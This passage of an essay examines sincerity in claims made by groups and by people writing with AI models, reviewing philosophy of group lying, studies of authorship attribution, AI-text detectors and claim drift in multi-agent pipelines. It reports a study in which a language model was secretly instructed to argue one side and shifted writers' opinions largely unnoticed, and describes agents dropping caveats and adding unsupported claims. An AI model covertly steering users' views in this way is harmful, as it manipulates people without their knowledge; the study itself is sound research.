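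Bryce Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg think that in some research no author can account for the whole paper. In a trial with many sites, for instance, teams decide for themselves such things as how much evidence is enough, and nobody oversees all of them. *Against Authorship*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), also gives multi-site trials and high-energy physics as examples of research with no unified perspective. If that is right, the 60% may be too precise, because contributors who apply different standards of evidence may not mean the same thing by "95% confident".

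### Group assertions and group lies

Perhaps sincerity belongs to the group rather than to its individual authors, since we readily say that companies and governments assert things and lie. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that any group with avowed purposes will run into the voting problem and must impose consistency on its views as a group. He thinks such groups count as subjects in their own right.

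Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, presents Lackey's account, on which a group can assert something in two ways. Its members can coordinate their actions to convey it together, as two scientists do when they write an article, or a spokesperson with the right authority can convey it for them. Garibay Garcia, in *Authority and group assertion*, rejects this division and argues that it gives neither necessary nor sufficient conditions for group assertion, but the division covers most published reports well enough.

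Speaking through a spokesperson is a form of proxy assertion. In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig gives the example of Barack Obama, who in 2017 denied through his spokesperson, Kevin Lewis, that he or any official in his White House had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. Whether the denial was sincere would depend on what Obama believed, and Lewis's opinion would hardly matter. Lackey thinks that a spokesperson for a group asserts nothing herself, because her job is to convey the group's view whether or not she agrees with it.

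Spokespeople also have to improvise. Suppose a reporter asks the drug company's spokesperson whether the drug works in people over 80, and she says yes. If she has the authority to answer such questions, the company has asserted something that nobody there had considered. Lackey accepts this result. According to the review of *The Epistemology of Groups* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that a group can assert what no member asserts, and lie when no member lies, because people can authorise someone else to speak for them, though not to believe for them.

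To tell whether a group is lying, then, we need to know what it believes. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) attributes the best-known answer to Margaret Gilbert, with amendments by Raimo Tuomela. On this "joint acceptance" account, a group believes whatever its members openly agree to let stand as the group's view. In *Group belief*, Lackey illustrates the account's appeal with a philosophy department whose members agree that Jane Smith is the most qualified applicant for its last graduate place. Each member actually thinks only that she is the applicant the administration is most likely to approve. But the department defends her merits and tries hard to recruit her, so one might say that it believes she is the most qualified.

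Lackey rejects the joint acceptance account because of a slightly fictionalised case about the tobacco company Philip Morris. All its directors believe that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. To protect the company's finances, they agree on the official position that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful. On the joint acceptance account, the company believes its own advertisements and isn't lying. That can't be right, and it also casts some doubt on the philosophy department, which is telling the administration something that none of its members believes.

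On Lackey's alternative, a group believes something, roughly, if enough of the members who matter to the decision believe it and their grounds don't clash too badly. Philip Morris then counts as lying. Hyska (2023), in *On group lies and lying to oneself*, argues that Lackey's accounts of group belief and group speech, taken together, may still let groups evade the charge of lying. This could happen if directors avoid learning about a risk, because they would then have no belief that their spokesperson's denial contradicts.

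Marsili objects instead that, on Lackey's account, a group asserts whatever it intends to convey. He imagines an e-cigarette company that knows its batteries can explode and advertises, truthfully, that the smoke is safe. The company is misleading its customers, but it hasn't asserted that the product is safe. For Marsili, a group asserts only what it explicitly presents as true and takes responsibility for.

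He also thinks that a group can lie without fully believing that its statement is false, as long as it is more confident that the statement is false than that it is true. In an example loosely based on the run-up to the Iraq war, security officials agree that Iraq is unlikely to have weapons of mass destruction, then announce that it has them. An oil company that declares its dispersants safe without checking has no view either way, so Marsili says it is bullshitting rather than lying. The department head who signed the relapse report was in much the same position, except that she may have assumed somebody else had checked.

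Marsili leaves open how to judge a group's sincerity when its members' confidence differs. In a group he describes, 20% of members think a claim likely true, 10% certainly true, 15% certainly false and 25% likely false, and 30% are uncertain. If we count heads, the group leans towards "false" by 40% to 30%. But if "likely true" means a 90% chance of being true, "likely false" a 40% chance and "uncertain" a 50% chance, the average is 53%, and the group leans slightly towards "true". A group that asserted the claim would therefore be lying if we count heads, but not if we average its members' confidence.

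The clinic report's three authors are also hard to classify. If the group's belief depends on its members' beliefs, their report recommends something the group believes clinics shouldn't do. Marsili doesn't think lying requires an intention to deceive, so the report could count as a lie. On the joint acceptance account, it could be sincere. I doubt anyone would be happy with either verdict, because the authors voted honestly but a reader would naturally take the recommendation to be their opinion.

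### Publishing without belief

Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, defend authors who publish what they don't believe. They discuss "public avowals", the claims scientists make in papers and talks to report results to other scientists, and take no position on whether these are assertions.

Dang and Bright imagine a scientist called Zahra, who spends months testing a new hypothesis by the best methods in her field. She knows that the existing research, on balance, doesn't support it, and she doesn't think she has proved it. She publishes a paper advocating it anyway. Her reviewers are sceptical but think the paper is a valuable contribution. Later research shows the hypothesis is false. Dang and Bright think Zahra did exactly what a scientist should do.

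Their historical example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued from 1907 to 1912 that X-rays and gamma rays consisted of neutral pairs of particles. This was false, and he knew that experiments by Charles Barkla counted against it. In a private letter of 1910 he called his theory "the best model to be devised at present" and claimed no more for it. But the dispute was useful. Bragg had studied high-energy X-rays, which seemed to behave like particles, and Barkla had studied lower-energy ones, which behaved more like waves. Their conflicting results helped physicists discover that the energy of X-rays depended on how they were produced.

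The evidence that Bragg didn't believe his theory is weaker than the evidence that it was false. Someone who calls a theory the best available model may tentatively believe it, and Bragg hedged some of his published claims with phrases like "almost surely". But Dang and Bright also argue more generally that science progresses when people pursue rival theories and report what they find, even though many of these theories will be false. A scientist who knows how often new findings in her field fail has reason to doubt her own. If she could publish only what she believed, she would have to remain ignorant of this record or irrationally assume it didn't apply to her, and Dang and Bright don't think a good system can require either.

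They propose a different norm. Each field determines how much of the earlier literature a researcher must consult and which methods she must follow. Her conclusion is fit to publish if she would be justified in believing it based on this literature and her own properly conducted study alone. Zahra can meet this standard while doubting her hypothesis, because her doubts come from other evidence.

The norm is demanding even though it doesn't require belief. The confidence interval from the trial of 160 people includes no effect. If that trial were the only evidence about the relapse drug, nobody would be justified in believing the unhedged sentence "The drug halves the risk of relapse," so the sentence would fail the norm.

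Dang and Bright also exclude claims aimed at policy-makers and the general public, which they think must meet a different standard. Specialists know to treat a surprising new paper as a reason for further research, but a doctor who reads a company's report may well act on it. Dang and Bright acknowledge that scientists could avoid the problem by making weaker claims, such as "According to our data, X causes Y". They set this option aside because they care more about which claims deserve further testing than about how those claims are worded. The wording matters a good deal to outside readers, who may not know which caveats a specialist would supply.

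### Four definitions of a sincere joint claim

A definition of sincerity for joint claims has to say whose beliefs matter, and how. Here are four candidates:

- Unanimity: every contributor believes the claim.
- Signatory belief: the person who signs believes the claim.
- Shared trust: each contributor believes her own part and has reason to trust the rest.
- Accepted procedure: the group reached the claim by a procedure that its members accept.

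Requiring unanimity is too strict, although it is the most direct extension of the definition for a single speaker and explains what seems wrong with the clinic report. *Against Authorship* asks what should happen when a researcher contributes an important piece of analysis to a paper but disagrees with its conclusion. Suppose a statistician does this for a report that her forty colleagues fully believe, and she hides nothing. It would be strange to call the report insincere because of her.

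A defender of unanimity could count only the contributors who put the claim forward as their own. *What's the point of authors?* distinguishes five roles that authorship plays: allocating credit, constructing a speaker, helping readers judge credibility, supporting accountability and creating an intellectual marketplace. The statistician could receive credit without being one of the speakers. This seems a good solution as long as readers can tell which contributors are speakers, which they can't do from a plain list of names.

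Signatory belief is easier to apply because it concerns only one person. But suppose the analysts know that the drug failed in a second trial and hide this from the department head, who reads the report carefully and believes it. She is sincere, yet her staff are using her to deceive the readers. The definition can also fail when the signatory doesn't believe the claim, such as when a press officer signs a statement that she privately doubts but that everyone she speaks for believes.

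One could reply that the definition applies only to signatories who speak for themselves, and that they must make reasonable enquiries before signing. This deals with the press officer and lazy signatories, but analysts who are good at hiding things could still deceive a signatory who made those enquiries. Readers can infer from the signatory's belief that one person endorses the claim, but not that the people who supplied her evidence were honest.

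Shared trust is closer to how large research teams work. Dang and Bright quote a medical editors' rule that members of an author group should have "full confidence in the accuracy and integrity" of each other's work. But people can have good reason to trust each part and little reason to trust the conclusion. In the report with fourteen parts, each contributor is 95% confident in their own part and has equally good reason to trust each of the others. They satisfy the definition even though they should think the conclusion is more likely false than true. If they worked this out and published the conclusion without hedging, they would be lying by Marsili's standard.

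The definition also overlooks how the parts fit together, which nobody checked in the relapse report.

The best reply is to treat fitting the parts together as a separate job. Whoever does it would have to believe that the parts together support the conclusion as worded, and she could multiply the probabilities and add "probably" where needed. With that addition, shared trust seems to me the most useful of the four definitions for a large team. The job is still demanding, because she must judge how far to trust people whose work she may not be able to check.

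Only the accepted-procedure definition makes the clinic report straightforwardly sincere. The obvious counterexample is Philip Morris, whose directors all accept how they reached their official position and know that the position is false. A defender could reply that the procedure must be a reasonable way of finding the truth. But *When do groups know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, discusses a jury that has to set aside hearsay and so reaches a verdict of innocence that none of its members believes. Nobody would accuse the jury of lying, even though ignoring persuasive evidence is an odd way to find the truth in a particular case.

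The jury differs from the tobacco company in two important ways. The rule about hearsay existed before the trial, so nobody chose it for the verdict it would produce. People also generally know that a verdict depends on what a court may consider, so they don't treat it as a report of the jurors' private opinions. Smokers had no such warning about the company's official position. If Ana, Ben and Chloe wanted to publish their recommendation honestly, they could explain that they voted on each premise and that none of them personally accepts the conclusion. Many readers would then ignore the recommendation, probably with good reason.

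### Replacing an author with a model

Suppose a model takes Chloe's place and gives the same answers she did. Ana and Ben disagree about whether the drug prevents relapses and whether its side effects are tolerable. The model's output breaks both ties, even if the model believes nothing. Without the model, they would have no majority for either premise and no recommendation to publish.

To apply a strict reading of unanimity to this report, we would need to know whether the model believes the conclusion, and so whether models have beliefs at all. If they don't, no report with a model among its contributors could be sincere. That would be absurd in the case of an honest scientist who asked a model to draft a paragraph and agreed with the result. It seems better to consider only what the people believe. The report still fails, because Ana and Ben both reject the recommendation. If a model invents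 a trial and both people believe it took place, their claim passes, as an honest error should.

Signatory belief applies as before, so a reader can judge whether the signatory is sincere without knowing anything about the model's inner states. But for the signatory's belief to be worth anything, she needs to know what the model contributed and how often it makes mistakes on similar tasks. She also faces a new version of the hidden trial problem, because a model might leave out a trial without anyone having decided to conceal it. She would then be as badly informed as if analysts had hidden the trial deliberately, but nobody would have deceived her.

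Shared trust applies only in part when one contributor is a model. It may make no sense to ask whether the model believes its own part, but the other contributors can still have reason to trust that part if someone has measured the model's reliability. Suppose a model replaces one of the ten people in the earlier calculation, and it gets this kind of task right 80% of the time in tests. Their confidence in the conclusion should then drop from about 60% to 0.95⁹ × 0.8, or about 50%. If nobody has tested the model on similar tasks, they have no good figure for the calculation.

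They also need to know whether other contributors used the same model, because the errors in their parts might then not be independent. Alternatively, a person could check the model's part and come to believe it herself. The definition would then apply as it does to a human team, but checking the work might take her nearly as long as doing it.

Accepted procedure needs only a small change. Ana and Ben can agree to give a model a vote, and it doesn't seem to matter whether the model agrees too. But to judge whether their procedure was reasonable, a reader would have to know which model they used, what instructions they gave it and whether it would give the same answers if asked again. If they kept rewriting the instructions until the model voted the way they wanted, they would have chosen the procedure for its result, much as the tobacco directors did.

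## How a person and a model lose track of who contributed what

A reader judging a report that Ana and Ben wrote with a model needs to know what the model contributed. Ana and Ben may not be able to say reliably, because people who write with a model are often wrong about which ideas were theirs, and some come to hold opinions that the model suggested. Software that examines the finished text can recover only part of who contributed what.

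### Whose words and whose ideas

In August 2026, the investor Stanley Druckenmiller published an opinion piece in the Wall Street Journal. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, classified all of it as AI-generated. According to *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026), Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI", and Paul Gigot, who edits the newspaper's opinion pages, said that what mattered was whether a piece reflected its author's original argument. Gigot added that nobody could doubt this was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion.

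Gigot made one point about where the argument came from and another about whether Druckenmiller believed it. Druckenmiller could sincerely hold an opinion even if he first read the argument for it in a model's draft. He could also have worked out every step himself and asked the model to write it up. The finished piece might look much the same either way, and Gigot didn't offer chat logs or other evidence of how Druckenmiller wrote it.

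A person can supply the idea for a text while a model supplies the wording, or the other way round. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, imagine a peer reviewer who notices that a proof breaks down when *n* = 2 and asks a model to expand her notes into a full review. A detector of AI wording would probably flag the review, although she found the flaw and can explain why the proof fails. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, describe a student who types every word of his essay but takes its central thesis from a model. He may struggle to defend that thesis.

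### Choosing from what a model offers

Often a model suggests several options and a person picks one. Suppose the analyst in the relapse example asks a model for three ways to phrase the finding. It offers "halves the risk of relapse", "cuts the risk of relapse by half" and "makes relapse half as likely", and she picks the first. She can truthfully say she chose the wording, but none of the options contained "may", so she never decided to make the claim certain.

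Kim and colleagues looked for decisions of this kind in 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Their tool, CoTrace, uses language models to divide what a user wants into small requirements, such as "include a rest stop after lunch", and to label who introduced or influenced each one. The chatbots accounted for only 11–26% of the shaping of goals, depending on the task, but for nearly all the work of carrying them out.

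Models did a larger share of the goal-shaping when the goals were more specific. They introduced about 33% of the individual requirements in academic writing and about 47% in data analysis. The scope and strength of a claim are details at this level, so a person could choose a report's topic and still leave a model to decide how broad and strong its conclusions are.

Users also typed requirements that a model had led them to. In 60% of a small sample of such cases, the user added or changed a requirement in reaction to something the model had produced, such as a draft. A chat log would show the draft and the user's words, but somebody would still have to judge whether the draft led to the requirement.

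Kim and colleagues also asked ten people to plan a trip with a model, rate each party's contribution, and then rate it again after seeing CoTrace's analysis. On a five-point scale, participants lowered their ratings of how much they had contributed to carrying out the work by an average of 1.8 points. Their ratings of how much they had shaped the goals changed by a full point on average, but some rose and others fell, so the average rating rose by only 0.2 points. One participant agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

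This is weak evidence that the first ratings were wrong. The study had only ten participants, all frequent AI users, and the numbers CoTrace displayed may have swayed them. CoTrace's labels were over 90% accurate in manual checks, but whether one remark influenced another is partly a matter of interpretation. The study does show that people can finish a conversation with a model quite unsure who did what.

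### Coming to believe the draft

A model's draft can also change what the writer thinks. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the US to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two groups received suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other. A third group wrote without help.

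People who wrote with the favourable model were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue that social media is good, and those who wrote with the critical model were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the model, so they weren't just accepting whatever it suggested.

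Afterwards, all participants answered a survey about their own opinions. In the unassisted group, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had written with the favourable model. The critical model shifted opinions the other way by a similar amount. The effects were small (0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations), and Jakesch and colleagues measured them in the same session, so they may have faded soon afterwards. The researchers had also made the models much more one-sided than an ordinary writing assistant would be.

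Few people noticed that the model's suggestions were unbalanced. When the model disagreed with them, 30% said so, and when it agreed with them, 10% did. Jakesch and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so they can attribute the ten-point difference in opinion to the model. But they can't tell which people changed their minds, partly because they didn't ask for opinions before the writing task. A participant who favoured social media after writing with the favourable model also couldn't be sure whether she would have favoured it anyway.

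If she believed what she posted, she was still sincere, wherever the belief came from. This seems right, because people get most of their opinions from others, and nobody would call a doctor insincere for repeating what a textbook had convinced her of. But the doctor can probably name the textbook, and if its authors withdraw a chapter, she knows to think again. Someone who doesn't realise that a model influenced her has no reason to reconsider when she hears that the model was biased.

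The writer's belief is also weaker evidence for a reader. Suppose a model and a person each answer a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right. If they work independently and agree, their answer is correct with probability 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%. If the person just adopts the model's answer, they will always agree, but the answer will be correct only 80% of the time, so a reader who treats the person's belief as a second opinion counts one source twice.

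If the department head had read the relapse report before signing it and found it convincing, she would have been sincere. But her belief that the drug halves the risk of relapse would have come from the same sentence that readers expect her signature to support. For her signature to add any support, she would have needed to look at the trial as well.

### Forgetting the source, or not mentioning it

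People also forget what a model gave them. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to suggest solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean. Each participant came up with 40 ideas of one to three keywords, half with a chatbot, and then wrote a sentence about each idea, again using the chatbot for half. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never worked on. For each sentence they recognised, they had to say whether they had used AI for the idea and whether they had used it for the wording.

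| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Person alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With the chatbot | Person alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person alone | With the chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With the chatbot | With the chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People were worst at remembering where an idea came from when the chatbot helped with the idea and they wrote the sentence themselves. They were right only 37.7% of the time, which is worse than chance and suggests that they tended to claim the ideas as their own. Zindulka and colleagues think that writing about an idea may make people feel they came up with it. If so, an author who carefully rewrites a model's suggestions in her own words may be especially likely to forget where they came from.

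Participants didn't seem to know their memories were this poor. They rated their confidence about these ideas at 80 out of 100 on average, not far below the 85 they gave for work done entirely alone. More confident participants were, if anything, slightly less likely to be right.

Real authors may do better or worse than these participants, who handled 40 small ideas in one session, didn't expect a memory test and couldn't look at their chat history. Someone who has spent a month on a report may remember its main argument well, but she will also have had far more exchanges with the model to keep track of. Zindulka and colleagues point out that journals and courts sometimes ask authors to declare their use of AI months after the work was done. By then, an author could sincerely make a false declaration.

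Other authors remember the model's part but don't mention it. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) describes two early studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people didn't consider themselves the owners or authors of text a model had generated, but didn't publicly declare the AI as its author either. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. They were also more willing to attribute ownership to a ghostwriter they believed was human than to an AI. If a report written with a model's help carries only a person's name, a reader can't tell whether the author forgot about the model or chose not to mention it.

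### What a percentage leaves out

Some writers sum up their contribution as a number. For *It was 80% me, 20% AI*, Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 professional writers who had just written short passages with AI tools. The researchers remark that it remains unclear what counts as a contribution from AI, and hard to say which parts of the writing process matter most.

Word counts don't measure how much each contributor changed a claim's meaning. The analyst supplied only "halves", one of the seven words in "The drug halves the risk of relapse", or about 14% of the sentence, but that word removed all the uncertainty from the claim. Weighting each edit by how heavily it changes the text doesn't solve the problem either. *MixDetect* (2026) presents a tool that estimates the AI editing of each word and defines the overall amount in a text as the scope of the editing multiplied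 by its intensity. A light edit that only tidies punctuation, with a scope of 0.8 and an intensity of 0.1, could therefore score the same 0.08 as a heavy edit that rewrites the conclusion, with a scope of 0.1 and an intensity of 0.8.

A more principled way to calculate shares is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing what several parties achieve together. It gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. Let *v* be 1 if a group can produce the claim and 0 if it can't. With one person and one model, the person's share is

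½ [*v*(person) − *v*(nobody)] + ½ [*v*(both) − *v*(model)].

Suppose an analyst has unpublished patient records and a model can carry out an analysis that she can't. Neither could produce the claim alone, so her share is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. Now suppose the counts are in a published table and the only remaining step is to divide 10% by 20%. Either could produce the claim alone, so her share is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. The model's share is also ½ in both cases.

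An equal split doesn't help a reader who doubts the claim, though it may be a fair way to divide a prize in both cases, which is the kind of problem the formula was designed for. If neither party could have produced the claim alone, she has to examine both the records and the analysis, because an error in either could have made the claim false. If either party could have produced it, she can ignore the model and ask the analyst to repeat the division. The value of *v*(both) − *v*(person) − *v*(model) is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, but this difference is lost when the values are averaged into a share.

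The values are also hard to determine. To know *v*(person), somebody has to work out what the person would have written without the model. Once she has read the model's draft, she can no longer show this by writing her own version.

Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, proposes to measure uncertainty about who wrote a text, rather than each party's share. The possible authors are a human, each of several models, and "unknown". If P(*a*|T) is the probability that *a* wrote the text T, its "authorship entropy" is

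H(A|T) = −Σ P(*a*|T) log₂ P(*a*|T),

where the sum runs over all the possible authors. If a human certainly wrote the text, the entropy is 0. If it is equally likely that a human wrote all of it or that one particular model did, the entropy is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss.

But a text may have two authors. Suppose everyone knows that a person wrote half of a report and a model wrote the other half. If we read these shares as probabilities, we again get an entropy of 1 bit, although there is no uncertainty about who wrote what. Finding the author's handwritten draft could reduce the entropy of the coin-toss text to 0, but no evidence could do this for the mixed report, because there is nothing left to find out. Srivastava also proposes authorship graphs, which link texts to the people and models behind them, and these suit the mixed report better.

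A high entropy can also hide the most important fact, which is whether a person wrote the text. If we know that one of eight models wrote a text, and each is equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. That is three times the entropy of the coin-toss text, even though we know that no person wrote this one.

### Detecting mixed text

Srivastava wrote in 2025 that even the best AI detectors were rarely more than 70% accurate. Results from 2026 are much better for texts that come entirely from one source. Across 19 tests on such texts, Rajendhran and colleagues found that the latest version of Pangram flagged 97.3% of AI-generated documents and only 0.3% of human ones.

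Whether an AI detector is right about a mixed text depends on what one wants to detect. In one set of essays by people, the detector Pangram flagged 54.6% as AI after a model had made minor corrections and 94.3% after a model had rewritten them without changing the content. The second figure is reasonable if the aim is to detect AI wording, because a model wrote most of those words. But anyone who concluded from the flags that the essays' ideas came from a model would nearly always be wrong.

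A model's edits can leave recognisable traces. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" appears about 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. But a person can easily delete such words, and some of the most important edits don't add any. If a model had deleted "may" from the relapse sentence, for example, the edit would have left no such word behind.

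Rajendhran and colleagues designed their own detector, IdeaLens, to look for the source of a text's ideas, meaning what the author decided to say. Another model first reduces each document to an outline of its points, which removes most of the original wording. The researchers trained IdeaLens to predict from these outlines whether Pangram would classify the whole document as human or AI. This is a clever way around the lack of data on who thought of what, but it assumes that the words and ideas in each training document came from the same source, which can't be true of all of them.

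To test IdeaLens, the researchers had models write documents from instructions based on human texts, ranging from a bare topic to a full outline of the human author's points. IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the documents written from a bare topic but only 6.8% of those written from a full outline, while Pangram still flagged 92.4% of the documents written from a full outline. When the outlines came from AI-generated texts instead, IdeaLens flagged over 96%, so longer instructions alone don't explain the drop.

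To test the opposite case, 17 computer scientists wrote 50 stories in their own words from outlines of AI-generated stories. IdeaLens flagged 68% and Pangram 8%. Of the 16 stories IdeaLens missed, 12 had elements of fantasy or speculative fiction. The writers of the missed stories had generally added events or details of their own, so some of the apparent errors may reflect real human ideas. Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge that a detector with only two answers doesn't cleanly handle documents whose ideas came from both a person and a model, which is probably usual for a co-produced claim.

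Rajendhran and colleagues also ran IdeaLens on Druckenmiller's opinion piece, and it gave a 98.3% probability that the ideas were AI-generated, above its threshold of 86.3%. They stress that this isn't direct evidence of how he wrote it. The result also doesn't contradict Gigot's remark about Druckenmiller's genuine opinion, because no analysis of the text can show what he believed when he published it.

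### Measuring what a model could not have supplied

Sharma and colleagues ask how much of a document's content a model couldn't easily have produced by itself. Their method, Value Over Language Model (VOLM), borrows its name from a baseball statistic that compares a player with a cheap replacement. The replacement here is a document that a model writes from a short description of the task, such as the headline of a news article. The method then works as follows:

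1. A model turns the document and its replacement into lists of facts.
2. The model writes new versions of both from those lists, so that the original wording drops out of the comparison.
3. A calculation shows how improbable each new version would be, word by word, to a model that had seen only the task description.
4. If the versions of the original document are significantly more surprising than those of the replacement, the procedure deletes some facts from both lists and repeats the comparison.

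The score is the fraction of a document's facts that the procedure has deleted when the document stops being more surprising than its replacement. If this happens when 30% of the facts remain, the document scores 0.7. In a test on 100 news articles, the median score was 0.7 for articles written by people and 0 for articles that a model wrote from the same headlines. Using a model to translate the human articles into German or Korean and back made little difference to the results.

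Some differences in style still affect VOLM scores. Text from a different model, or text that software had paraphrased to evade detectors, scored as somewhat more original than it should have. The scores also depend on which model supplies the replacement. Sharma and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and a more capable model might predict the same articles better.

Even a perfect VOLM score wouldn't identify who had an idea, and Sharma and colleagues warn against using scores as proof of authorship. A reviewer who works out an obvious objection for herself will score low, because a model could have raised it too. "Value" here doesn't mean truth or merit either. Someone who invented a trial with unusual results could score well, because a model wouldn't have predicted them. If the headline says that a drug halves the risk of relapse, that claim will add little to the score,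 since the model starts with it.

### A disputed discovery

Suppose an AI company announces that its model helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group replies that it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with the model.

Both accounts could be true. The model may have drawn a conclusion from the group's findings that the researchers had missed, and then "helped to discover" would be fair to both sides. If the model mostly restated what the researchers had told it, the phrase would be much too generous. The Shapley value can be used to divide the credit only once we know what each side could have done alone. Each side gets half if neither could have made the discovery alone, and the group gets everything if it could have done so but the model couldn't.

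The two sides disagree about who made the discovery rather than who wrote it up, so a detector of AI text wouldn't help much. The group's dated notes and its conversations with the model, if it kept them, would be better evidence because they could show what the researchers had found before they consulted the model and what it told them. People might still disagree about whether four years of findings amounted to a discovery before anyone had drawn the final conclusion.

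## How claims change and lose their sources as they pass between models

An agent in the middle of a pipeline often receives only the text that the previous agent wrote. It then has no way to look up where a claim came from, whereas a person who forgets the source of an idea can sometimes find it in a chat log. If the text contains no caveat, the agent can't tell whether an earlier agent deleted one or there never was one.

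### What one agent hands to the next

Suppose a local newspaper reports on 4 March that, according to one councillor, Mill Bridge may close for repairs in spring. Four agents then turn the article into travel advice:

1. The retrieval agent reads the article and writes, "A councillor says Mill Bridge may close in spring (*Gazette*, 4 March)."
2. The summarising agent, which has instructions to be concise, shortens this to "Mill Bridge may close in spring (*Gazette*)." The prediction now seems to be the newspaper's own.
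3. The merging agent adds two confirmed closures and writes, "Mill Bridge, Station Road and the ring road will close in spring." It drops the citation, which covered only one of the three roads, and uses the same verb for all of them.
4. The advice agent writes, "Avoid Mill Bridge from March to May." It has chosen the months itself.

Human editors often make changes like these. But a person who did all four jobs would remember the article and might notice that the advice goes beyond it. Here, only the retrieval agent saw the article. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a general obstacle to tracing errors, since each agent's context holds only part of the information an investigator needs.

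A log of all four messages would show that the article led to the advice, but not that it justified the advice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to record what agents do. They point out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action even though it supports nothing. The councillor's remark influenced the advice about Mill Bridge, but it supports only the claim that the bridge may close.

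### One claim, five summaries

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much claims change in a pipeline. From FEVER, a fact-checking dataset of 185,445 claims, they chose only claims that the evidence from Wikipedia was insufficient to support or refute. Each claim passed through five agents in turn. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one, and none remembered any earlier work.

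Cao and Dou used five small open models: Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Granite 3.3 8B. Each model did all five jobs in its own pipeline and one job in a mixed pipeline that used all five models. The researchers ran every claim three times with different random seeds, because a model's output varies between runs.

They also compared two kinds of handoff. In the text-only runs, an agent received only the previous agent's summary. In the others, it also received a provenance record listing the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return these fields with the claim.

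Another model then estimated whether each output followed from the original claim and whether the claim followed from the output. If both were true, the output counted as equivalent. Otherwise it had expanded the claim, kept only part of it, contradicted it or lost it. The table gives the share of equivalent outputs. The single-model figures are averages over the five models, and the names in the first column apply only to the mixed pipeline.

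| Stage | One model, text only | One model, with record | Five models, text only | Five models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Qwen) | 74.7% | 98.1% | 93.5% | 100% |
| 2 (Gemma) | 68.9% | 97.3% | 90.3% | 100% |
| 3 (Llama) | 65.8% | 97.1% | 79.3% | 100% |
| 4 (Mistral) | 64.0% | 97.0% | 41.6% | 95.8% |
| 5 (Granite) | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |

Without a record, fewer than a third of the mixed pipeline's final outputs matched the original claim. Another 28.9% added something to it, 20.7% contradicted it, 12.3% lost it and 6.7% kept only part of it. Cao and Dou also divided each output into small factual units and counted those that neither the original claim nor the available evidence supported. The share of unsupported units rose from 0.06 after the first agent to 0.59 after the fifth in the mixed pipeline, and from 0.21 to 0.31 in the single-model pipelines.

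The table gives reason to doubt that mixing models is dangerous, because the models seem to differ a good deal from each other. Qwen's job at stage one was the same in the mixed pipeline as in its own. If it kept about 93.5% of claims intact in both, the other four models must have averaged only about 70% on their first attempt for the average across all five to be 74.7%. The mixed pipeline's largest fall, nearly 38 points, came at Mistral's stage. Mistral may summarise poorly, or the text it received may have been easy to misread. Cao and Dou always ran the models in the same order, and they acknowledge that their results can't separate the effect of a model from that of its position.

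Another difficulty is that the prompt called for a "verified" summary but gave the agents nothing to verify the claim with. A model that tried to verify the claim might have corrected it from memory or replied that it could find no evidence. That reply would have been more honest than repeating the claim, but it would have counted against the pipeline because the measure rewards repetition.

FEVER's claims are also mostly short, plain statements with no source or hedge. Any doubt about a claim was in its label, which the text-only agents never saw. The text-only results therefore show how content changes, but not how often agents would have deleted a "may". Larger models might also summarise more faithfully than these five.

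### Copying a record and using it

With a record attached, the mixed pipeline kept 95.7% of claims intact to the end, and the share of unsupported detail was 0.03 instead of 0.59. Some of this improvement may be due to copying, because an agent that must receive and return a claim in the same labelled field can repeat it word for word. In the first three stages of the mixed pipeline, every output was equivalent to the original, and the average distance in meaning between them rounded to 0.000, where 0 means identical, which is what near-verbatim copying would produce.

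A good test would be to put the claim in a labelled field and leave out the source, status and history. If claims survived equally well, the record's other contents would not explain their survival. Cao and Dou leave testing the separate components to future work. Copying is a good way to pass a claim along, but it won't help the merging agent in the Mill Bridge example, which has to fit several claims into one sentence.

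The records themselves survived less well than the claims. A record counted as complete at a given stage only if the agent returned a valid format with some claim text in it, the same status, source and evidence that it had received, and the correct history. In the single-model pipelines, between 84.3% and 93.6% of records passed at each stage. If failures at different stages were independent, the proportion that passed at all five would be

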